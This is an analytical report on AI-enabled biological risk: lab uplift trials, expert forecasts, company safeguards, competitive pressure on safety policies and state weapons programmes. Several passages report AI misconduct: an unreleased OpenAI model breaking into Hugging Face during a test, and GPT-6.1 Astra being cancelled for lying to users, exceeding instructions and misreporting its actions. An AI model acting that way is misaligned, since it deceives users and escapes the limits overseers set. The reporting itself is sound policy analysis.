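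A more serious problem for the sceptics is that novices may be the wrong people to study. Trained scientists already have the manual skills and can recognise a bad answer, so AI's advice on planning and troubleshooting may help them more. Anthropic's written trials offer some support for this, but no public trial has yet measured how much AI helps trained scientists in a laboratory. Sceptics can reply that there are far fewer trained scientists than novices, that almost none of them want to cause a pandemic, and that AI does not give them a reason to.

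Models have also improved since the trial. Most participants used systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Newer agents can do more of the computer work, and laboratory automation might eventually replace some of the manual work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, but the laboratory is simulated and the organisms are harmless. Lack of knowledge was not the novices' only problem in 2025, so higher scores on knowledge tests may not carry over to the laboratory. A model that could watch a beginner work and point out mistakes might make a bigger difference.

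Racing makes this dispute harder to resolve because it leaves less time to study each model. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By December 2026, the models it tested were several generations old. Companies and governments therefore have to judge current models from written tests and a trial of older models.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

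The probability of an epidemic depends on uplift, but also on how many people would try to cause one, what they would have access to, and how well the world would respond. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

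Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked a similar question before and after showing participants the Active Site results, but also counted outbreaks that cause at least $1 trillion in damage. The table gives the experts' median forecasts from the first survey and the whole group's from the second.

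| What forecasters assumed | Median risk per year |
|---|---|
| **2025 survey** | |
| Nothing in particular about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on AI models and in DNA synthesis | 0.4% |
| **Later survey** | |
| Nothing in particular, before the Active Site results | 0.3% |
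| Nothing in particular, after the results | 0.2% |
| A repeat of the trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| A repeat of the trial finds that half of participants succeed | 1.3% |

If the annual risk stayed constant, 0.3% would mean about a 3% chance of such an epidemic over a decade, and 1.5% would mean about 14%. Since such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean at least 1,200 extra deaths a year on average.

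The 0.4% estimate is for the scenario in which the risk would otherwise be 1.25%. It applies if AI companies prevent users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law requires synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check orders and customers. The experts therefore thought that safeguards could undo most of the added danger if companies and governments adopted them.

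Most participants in the first survey did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast would then put the risk at 1.5% a year. The later survey, which began after o3's result, started from a median of only 0.3%. The participants and the question were different, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that people worried more about a high test score when it was hypothetical than after it had happened, perhaps because they had imagined that an AI so good at virology questions would also be very useful in a laboratory.

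The later group made the opposite mistake, overestimating how many people in the trial would succeed. Its median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. Specialists in AI and biology have thus expected high test scores too late and practical help too soon, which is a reason not to put too much confidence in any single forecast.

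After learning the results, only 26 of the 65 people who answered the second time lowered their estimate of the risk, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They also expected little progress in future trials, with median forecasts of a 7% success rate for the AI group in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues wonder whether these forecasts will prove too low, as forecasts of test scores did.

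The forecasts behind these medians also varied widely. In the later survey's first round, a quarter were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times higher. The later survey counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and neither survey's question was limited to altered pathogens, so the figures do not measure the risk of an engineered pandemic specifically. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Luca Righetti worked on both the Active Site trial and the 2025 survey, and Bridget Williams worked on both surveys. The forecasts are more useful for showing what informed people think would raise or lower the risk than for estimating its size.

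### Company assessments in late 2026

AI companies now treat their best models as biologically dangerous, partly as a precaution. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a "High" rating for biological risk, its first for any product. The rating is for models that can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but applied the rating because it could no longer rule it out.

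OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra the same rating, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models received it too. None of these models has received the higher "Critical" rating for biology, which covers new threats as well as known ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and 11% on two tests of biological design, below OpenAI's provisional thresholds for concern of 30% and 90%.

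OpenAI has retired both tests behind those seemingly reassuring scores. In one, some versions of the model had found a hint about the answers in a label. The other judged designs by a different AI model's predictions instead of laboratory results. Astra also scored below OpenAI's threshold on a newer test, but OpenAI admits that it is difficult to know where that threshold should be, and chose it partly by surveying 14 outside experts. SecureBio's independent testing found no sudden jump in biological ability from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which did better on some tests and worse on others.

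Anthropic draws a similar line between known and new weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known weapons but had not crossed its threshold for new ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic again treated its newest model, Mythos 5.1, as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but not as a replacement for rare experts.

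The companies' ratings go further than the laboratory evidence, since the only large trial found at most a modest benefit for novices. The ratings may still be right, because the rated models are newer than the ones in the trial. A company that waited for proof of danger might also get it from an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists, and Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% thought AI was already making it meaningfully more likely that someone would develop a biological weapon, or would make it so within two to three years. The survey measures concern, however, and the respondents had no better laboratory evidence than anyone else.

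Real cases of suspected misuse are also hard to interpret. Bettelheim and Owens report that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models to support biological weapons development. Two involved researchers who wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses, work that scientists also do to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but said it is hard to tell what such users intend, especially when they are sophisticated enough to hide their motives.

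## Does competition between AI companies weaken their biological safeguards?

The leading AI companies now treat their best models as biologically dangerous, so the safeguards between those models and the public matter a great deal. Many of these safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. Companies also vet customers who need fuller access, look for suspicious accounts and try to stop thieves from copying a model's parameters.

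Biological safeguards take money and time, and they drive away some customers. A classifier strict enough to block a terrorist's questions will sometimes block a vaccine researcher's too. Suppose it wrongly blocks one harmless biology question in 200. A laboratory that asks 1,000 such questions a week would get about five refusals, and might switch to a rival whose model answers everything. If enough customers switched, the company would have to weaken its safeguards or lose market share.

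Companies publish few figures for these costs. Anthropic (2026) described the cost of its stronger biological safeguards as reasonable when it announced a new version of its safety policy. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI says that a different safeguard, monitoring its models for signs of dangerous behaviour, adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. So a company in a race will sometimes accept a large cost, at least after an embarrassing incident.

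A company can also weaken a safeguard for reasons unrelated to its rivals. It may want to save money, conclude that the danger is smaller than it thought, or discover that it promised something technically impossible. Competition is the cause only if the company would have decided differently without rivals.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires any model the company rates High for biological risk to have adequate safeguards before release. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if another leading developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is.

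OpenAI argues that a rival's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". This is partly right, because if anyone can get the same help from an unguarded model, blocking it in ChatGPT prevents few attacks and still inconveniences researchers. But the argument works only if the other model is about as helpful as ChatGPT. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to overestimate how helpful a rival's model is when it wants to relax its own rules.

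The requirement to stay more protective than rivals is also weaker than it looks. Suppose OpenAI's classifiers stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates has the final say and can decide without the group.

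Fortune (2025) reported immediate objections to the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. A less conspicuous passage may matter as much, because it has the advisory group take into account the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it considers whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI does not have to announce when it does this, so a careless rival could influence an ordinary release decision without anyone invoking the competitor clause.

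The framework's fixed baselines resist this kind of drift. OpenAI rates a model's biological danger by comparing its help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline for its threshold on new weapons. If they compared models with today's tools, each dangerous release would make the next one look more acceptable. With a fixed baseline, rivals can still affect how much protection a company thinks is worthwhile, but not whether it rates its own model as dangerous.

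OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* rated a new model under it. A month earlier, the company had said it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. Constantin attributes the rewrite to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability, not to competition. The competitor clause only describes what OpenAI might do, so if the new version drops the clause or removes its conditions, that will be better evidence of how the company responds to rivals.

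Google DeepMind has reserved a similar right, as Brundage noted in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. According to Semafor, the chief executives of DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

There are also signs that OpenAI spends less time on safety checks than it used to. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI explains in its framework that it can now improve models more often and with less training, so it needs automated tests that keep up, with slower studies when its advisers ask for them. That may be true, but a company without rivals would not have to release each improvement so quickly, so competition probably explains part of the change. The evidence that OpenAI has cut its safety staff is weaker. The Financial Times reported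 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic itself says that competition affected its decision to loosen its safety policy in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The replacement is much looser, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as the most significant update so far.

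Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

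Anthropic was acting on a prediction, though, and acknowledges that the situation it describes, in which a careful company stops and reckless ones overtake it, has not yet arisen. Its February announcement gives other reasons for changing the policy. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was biologically dangerous, which made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act, and American politics had turned against regulation. One company might also have been unable to achieve some of the old policy's protections alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that the highest standard of security against theft by states is "currently not possible".

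A company without competitors could also have promised something impossible, but it could have waited until the protection existed. Anthropic thought that waiting would let others take the lead, so competition seems to be why a technical problem led it to abandon the promise. We should be a little cautious about this explanation, because a company that wants to keep growing would rather blame its rivals than its own ambitions.

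Anthropic kept more of its biological safeguards than news coverage might suggest. Whatever other companies do, it plans to maintain or improve the protections meant to keep its AI from helping people with known weapons. These include classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting ways around the safeguards, and security against theft.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises to do itself is larger for new weapons, which it defines as those that could cause harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19. It recommends that the whole industry build safeguards strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers, with much better security against theft. For itself, it promises only to extend its existing level of protection to more kinds of use and to share its findings about the most worrying threats with policymakers, which is a weaker promise than it makes for less dangerous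 weapons.

| | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Anthropic's 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against help with known weapons | OpenAI may lower them if a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable ones | Anthropic plans to keep or improve them whatever rivals do |
| Safeguards against help with new weapons | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but the competitor clause also applies | Existing level of protection for more uses, with no unilateral promise to meet the stricter industry standard |
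| Disclosure when rivals' behaviour affects the decision | A public announcement if OpenAI uses the clause | A published analysis of how rivals compare, if the comparison helps justify going ahead despite high industry-wide risk |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, plus the board and an oversight trust if the comparison plays a major role |

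Anthropic has also made two promises that depend on competitors but push towards caution. It says that if it is clearly ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match their level of protection. Both promises fit the models of a race, in which a large lead or trust between rivals makes it easier to be cautious. However, the promises apply only to systems that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, so an AI model could be very dangerous in biology without triggering either.

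In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he prefers an open retreat to quietly breaking the old policy later. The retreat matters beyond Anthropic because the original policy was meant to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and one of the companies most committed to that idea has now concluded that it cannot go far alone.

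Anthropic still listed the July text as its current policy on 2 December 2026. Earlier changes show that companies also loosen rules for other reasons. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its biological safeguards to protect against theft by sophisticated employees. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a general way around the filters than from a theft. This argument is plausible, and would be equally plausible if Anthropic had no competitors. But the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it.

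### When a similar model is free to download

Open-weight models make one company's caution less valuable. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions before publishing it, but users can undo that training on their own computers. Mozilla estimates that Chinese open-weight models are about four months behind American models. If that is right, the safeguards on an American model only delay access to its abilities by about four months.

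Most comparisons of American and Chinese models measure general ability, so the delay could be longer or shorter in biology. Even four months would give other defenders some time to prepare. But if the benefit lasts only a few months, a company gets less protection for its ongoing spending on safeguards, which makes them harder to justify to its investors.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, may shorten the delay further. Classifiers should stop a rival from collecting the most dangerous answers, but they do not stop it from collecting millions of harmless ones, which might improve its model's general reasoning about biology. A company that filters carefully but sells access widely may still help less careful developers catch up. It could prevent this completely only by keeping its best model to itself, which would cost far more than running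 a classifier. In 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from the requirements for its weaker models because those models were not yet dangerous, but said that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones.

Competition is one reason companies publish their models' parameters. A company that cannot outsell OpenAI may still win users and influence by giving its model away. But some developers believe in open research, and many scientists want models they can inspect, modify and run without sending confidential data to someone else. These reasons would remain if the race ended, so we cannot attribute all the danger from open-weight models to racing.

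Western developers have published some assessments of the biological risk from open-weight models. OpenAI treats the release of a model's parameters as a significant change that may require a new assessment under its framework. Before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology, to imitate what an attacker might do. This version was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High capability threshold. The researchers also found that it was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

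The test was careful because it measured what the model could do with its safeguards removed. The comparison with other open-weight models is more worrying. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, but after ten such releases the total increase may be large. Meta's 2025 framework has the same problem because it reserves its most serious rating for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model may look safer if a competitor has already released something similar.

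Some published work also covers Chinese models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, including biological ones. When the laboratory tested Chinese and Western models, it could not rule out that most belonged in its middle category for biological and chemical risk, where developers should add safeguards and control access. Earlier that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's R1 was the worst model his company had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons, although he did not think it was dangerous yet. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls on China, so his comment is weaker evidence than an independent test. All these assessments predate Kimi K3.

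### Caution despite competition

Competition does not always weaken safeguards, and rivals sometimes copy each other's precautions. Anthropic introduced stronger biological protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models were safe, although it also could not show that they were dangerous enough to need the protections. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Anthropic says that some other companies have since adopted classifiers similar to its own, and that OpenAI and DeepMind published broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one in 2023.

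Anthropic has continued to invest in these safeguards since it dropped its promise to pause. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find weaknesses in its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outside testers it pays to report them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, but it appears to be trying to do more than the minimum.

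In these cases, companies accepted moderate costs. But Anthropic warns that a company acting alone may not be able to afford stronger safeguards. The evidence so far suggests that competition has not stopped the leading companies from adding classifiers, but has made at least one of them unwilling to promise much more.

The act of caution that looks most expensive came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive people and to exceed its instructions. According to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026), the two tests on which it did worse measured whether it kept to what users had authorised and whether it reported what it had done.

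OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied to users and exceeded their instructions, not because of a biological risk. Those faults also make a model a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. That reason would be weaker for a model that would help a terrorist, because it might work perfectly for everyone else, and most of the people it endangered would not be OpenAI's customers. OpenAI also lost less by cancelling than it might seem, because it had other new models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, but it does not show whether the company would withhold its only competitive model because of a biological risk.

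OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra itself may be a better guide. Under the company's framework, a Critical rating in either hacking or biology means that development must stop until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for hacking. The company paused training for about two weeks and put its largest new training run on hold. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and described stronger safeguards, then launched the model that month.

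A supporter of OpenAI could say that the rule worked because the company slowed down and added protections before the launch, while a critic could say that a company with no rivals would have spent more than a few weeks checking protections against an unprecedented danger. The dates are consistent with both views, but they suggest that if a model reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI would pause briefly to prepare new safeguards rather than halt for a long time.

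Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has gone further by pausing the general release of new frontier models.

Fear of lawsuits and scandal also encourages caution. A company whose chatbot helped cause a pandemic might not survive the public reaction. But victims would struggle to prove that the chatbot made the difference if the attacker had also used textbooks, search engines and other models, and no company could pay for more than a tiny part of the damage. The developer of an open-weight model would be even harder to hold responsible, since it would probably have no record of what the attacker had asked. Concern for reputation may be more effective than the threat of lawsuits, because business customers, employees and governments can punish a company that seems reckless before any disaster happens. A good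 safety record may also attract them.

Legislation has begun to add to this pressure. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require the leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But the companies write these plans themselves, and some of their safeguards go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI describes its legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and its own approach, including practices that exceed those duties, in its Preparedness Framework. The voluntary safeguards are the easiest for a company to weaken if a rival gets ahead.

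### An illustration: what a two-year delay might cost

Experts estimated for Williams and colleagues that the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 1.5% without strong safeguards and 0.4% with them. If racing delayed those safeguards by two years, the chance of at least one such epidemic during the delay would be about 3.0% instead of 0.8%. That increase of about 2.2 percentage points would mean at least 2,200 extra deaths on average.

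This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the two-year delay is invented. The result also assumes that the experts' median forecasts are correct and that the risk stays constant from year to year, and it combines forecasts from different scenarios. The 1.5% forecast is for AI that matches top virologists on a test, while the 0.4% forecast is for AI that enables half of non-experts to make a known virus, with safeguards in place. Without the safeguards, the experts' forecast for that second scenario is 1.25%. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

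| Assumptions | Added risk |
|---|---|
| 1.5% a year without safeguards, 0.4% with them, two-year delay | 2.2 percentage points |
| 1.25% a year without safeguards, 0.4% with them, two-year delay | 1.7 points |
| 1.5% a year without safeguards, 0.4% with them, six-month delay | 0.6 points |
| 0.2% a year without safeguards, as in the later survey, two-year delay | At most 0.4 points |

The calculation also counts the whole delay as an effect of racing. The safeguards in the forecast include a law on synthesis screening, and legislatures are often slow even when nobody is racing. The leading AI companies introduced their own classifiers before they had proof they needed them, so the delay for that safeguard may have been close to zero.

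Other assumptions make the figure too low. The calculation uses the same arrival date for dangerous AI with or without a race, but racing would probably bring it sooner and lengthen the period without protection. It also treats the safeguards as fully effective once they arrive. If a capable open-weight model is already available by then, classifiers on other companies' models will not bring the risk down to 0.4%, and people who downloaded the open-weight model will still have it after the two years end.

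## Could rivalry between states revive biological weapons programmes?

Safeguards on commercial AI would do little to stop a government that wanted biological weapons, since a state can train its own models and employ its own biologists. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) argues that it may be impossible to keep the necessary abilities from states, so prevention depends on what governments want. An AI race could change what governments want by making them more suspicious of one another.

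The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, and 186 states belonged to it at the end of 2024. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use, so states could keep them in case an enemy used them first. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), a US non-profit, that policy failed to prevent a biological arms race.

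### Why defence looks like offence

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include protection against disease. A vaccine laboratory may need a dangerous pathogen for testing, and a weapons laboratory may keep the same one, so the two differ mostly in what their scientists intend. According to NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), the treaty's critical weakness is that hostile intent is hard to prove and that the treaty lacks verification as a result.

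Biology has its own security dilemma. A state that fears an attack studies dangerous pathogens to prepare its defences. Its rival cannot tell whether the work is defensive, so it starts similar work, which seems to confirm the first state's fears.

Inspections might not help much. Yassif and colleagues write that even if inspectors learn which pathogens a laboratory holds, they may not be able to tell what they are for. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret weapons programme. If inspectors would find nothing suspicious in 95% of innocent countries and 75% of guilty ones, a clean inspection would lower the government's estimate only to about 8%.

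The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to exchange information about their research every year, and just over 110 did so in 2024, but nobody has the job of checking what they submit. The treaty's support office had three full-time staff in 2023.

Talks on verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, and its members set up a new working group in 2022. By late August 2026 the group had agreed on most of its draft report and had five working days left, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the newly agreed text on verification covers what future discussions might include, so even a successful outcome would not lead to inspections soon. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole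 process risks imploding". On 7 December UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that AI and other advances were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

President Trump has proposed to the UN General Assembly that AI systems help oversee and enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) welcome the proposal as a significant milestone. AI might detect unusual purchases or gaps in what a country publishes, but it would still be hard to determine why a laboratory was doing its research. A government that distrusts its rival would probably distrust the rival's AI too.

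### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. It placed part of the work in a network of supposedly civilian institutes (Pilch and Pomper, 2020, *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era*). The programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades, yet American intelligence grossly underestimated it. A former director of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War (Cross and Carus, 2025, *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*).

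If intelligence agencies could misjudge a programme of that size, they could miss a small one. They have also overestimated how advanced a programme was, as the Allies did with Germany's biological weapons during the Second World War. In the same war, Western governments had little idea how large Japan's programme was.

It is less clear how much rivals' programmes mattered in the Soviet case. Soviet work accelerated after the Second World War, when Moscow learned of the Japanese, American, British and Canadian programmes. But the expansion of the early 1970s came after President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Pilch and Pomper describe the new Biological Weapons Convention and the arrival of genetic engineering as an opportunity for the Soviet Union to gain a military advantage. A state may therefore cheat out of fear that its rival is armed, or to gain an advantage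 over a rival that has disarmed. Openness between rivals could reduce the fear, but only a good chance of getting caught would discourage a state seeking an advantage.

Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed. The U.S. State Department (2025) believes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" it, and also accuses North Korea of having an offensive programme. It thinks Iran still intends to do research for offensive purposes, but admits that it struggles to distinguish some of Iran's permitted work from work the treaty bans. It has concerns about military research in China and lacks the information to judge whether China eliminated a past programme. These accusations are good evidence that the United States suspects its rivals, whether or not each one is right. They come from one government, which has not published most of the intelligence behind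 them.

### What an AI race could add

American suspicion of China already extends to AI. The State Department says that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with possible weapons applications. This judgement is about China's abilities, and it would apply to any country with good biologists and internet access. But governments tend to worry about what a rival could do when they cannot tell what it intends.

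AI could also make these suspicions harder to dispel. Satellites can photograph a weapons factory, but a computer that designs proteins looks the same from outside whether its owners want a medicine or a weapon. If AI allowed a few dozen people to do work that once took hundreds, a secret programme would leave fewer traces. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it is a reasonable guess because biological research was hard to observe long before AI.

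Governments might then speed up their own research. A government that thought its rival's laboratories were pulling ahead might want to know what an AI-designed pathogen could do, and its scientists might argue that they had to make one to find out. Even if the government wanted only to build defences, the rival would have good reason to be alarmed. There is no public evidence that the AI race has led any government to do this.

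Moving from defensive research to weapons is a much bigger step, and Cross and Carus doubt that fear of a rival would be enough to cause it. They find little evidence that fear was the main reason for past programmes. In the American case, they argue, officials used poor intelligence about Germany to justify the programme, but it was not why they started it, and influential scientists were already interested in the weapons. They also note that Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States and others of making biological weapons, without any sign that another country has armed itself in response. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the security dilemma predicts a reaction only from states that are afraid, and most governments did not believe the accusations.

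A weaker state might also want biological weapons as a deterrent if it doubted that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. Yassif and colleagues write that one reason for a state to have a biological programme might be to gain a cheaper alternative to nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus reply that biological weapons make a poor deterrent. A state has to reveal a weapon for it to deter anyone, and revealing a biological one would mean admitting to breaking the convention. Rivals also could not easily judge the weapon's strength, since states rarely keep stockpiles that anyone could count.

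Britain, France and the United States all gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones, which supports Cross and Carus. However, those countries trusted their nuclear deterrents, so their choices are weak evidence of what a state would do if it lost that trust. Such a state might hint at a biological capability without admitting to one. This part of the argument is almost entirely conjecture, because both AI's effect on nuclear forces and how a state would react to it are uncertain.

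### Why states may hold back

Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900. The number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, and would be four today even if Iran and China were included. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Great advances in biology have not reversed the decline, so better technology does not seem to be enough to make states want these weapons.

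This is the best evidence against a new arms race, but Cross and Carus can count only the programmes that somebody has discovered, and they say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small secret ones. The peak also came just after the convention took effect, so signatures alone did not stop states from cheating.

The most persuasive reason for restraint is that a contagious disease may spread to the people who released it. In 1941 a Japanese biological attack in China infected nearly 10,000 of Japan's own troops and killed 1,700 of them. COVID-19 showed every government how quickly a disease can cross borders. Yassif and colleagues agree that a global catastrophe would not serve the political, economic or military aims of most states.

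That restraint would weaken if a government thought it could confine an attack to its enemies or protect its own population first. Even if mistaken, this belief could lead to an attack. AI might encourage the belief by making weapon designs look more precise and vaccines quicker to develop, though this is also a guess.

Cross and Carus think states are more likely to use biological weapons for assassination, sabotage or attacks on an enemy's economy than for mass killing. Many such operations would not need a contagious pathogen. If a state programme did cause a pandemic, it would more plausibly be through an accident or a limited attack that spread too far than through a deliberate decision to start one.

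### Accidents

A biological weapons programme can kill people even if the government never uses the weapons. In 1979 an accidental release from a Soviet military institute caused a large outbreak among civilians. A government that is breaking a treaty also has a strong reason to hide an accident, which could delay treatment and let a contagious disease spread.

Most laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens do not work on weapons, and AI may increase their number too. In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that AI will probably increase the volume and speed of biological work and lead more people to attempt ambitious experiments. They are particularly worried about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but lack the training or equipment to work safely.

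The number of accidents could then grow faster than the number of laboratories. If 100 well-run laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, there would be one such accident a year on average. Adding 50 less careful laboratories, each with a 3% chance, would increase the number of laboratories by half but raise the average to 2.5 accidents a year.

Those figures are illustrative, and GovAI's forecast is untested. GovAI acknowledges that most laboratory accidents have limited consequences and that most of the extra research will be beneficial. Much of the added danger would come from AI even without a race, because cheaper and easier research would attract more people. A race would add to the danger if laboratories skipped precautions to get results before their competitors. GovAI's proposals are partly meant to reduce that temptation, and include making access to the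 riskiest AI models depend on proof of good safety practice and setting standards for when automated laboratories must stop an experiment for review.

### An outbreak during a nuclear crisis

A disease outbreak could also contribute to a nuclear war if a government mistook it for an attack. Pilch and Pomper warn that leaders might misread a natural outbreak this way, or that an attacker might use one as cover. A Hoover Institution thought experiment sets the 1918 influenza in a modern crisis. The disease appears at an American military base, spreads to troops overseas and then to their allies, and returns in a deadlier form. The FBI also arrests two foreign agents trying to bring a different pathogen into the country, and the president's advisers have strong arguments for a nuclear response.

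The case for blaming the other country in this story would be much weaker without the arrests. COVID-19 is a more reassuring example. It killed millions of people, began in a country the United States considers a rival, and left investigators arguing about its origin, yet it did not cause a nuclear crisis. But the two countries were not close to war when it began.

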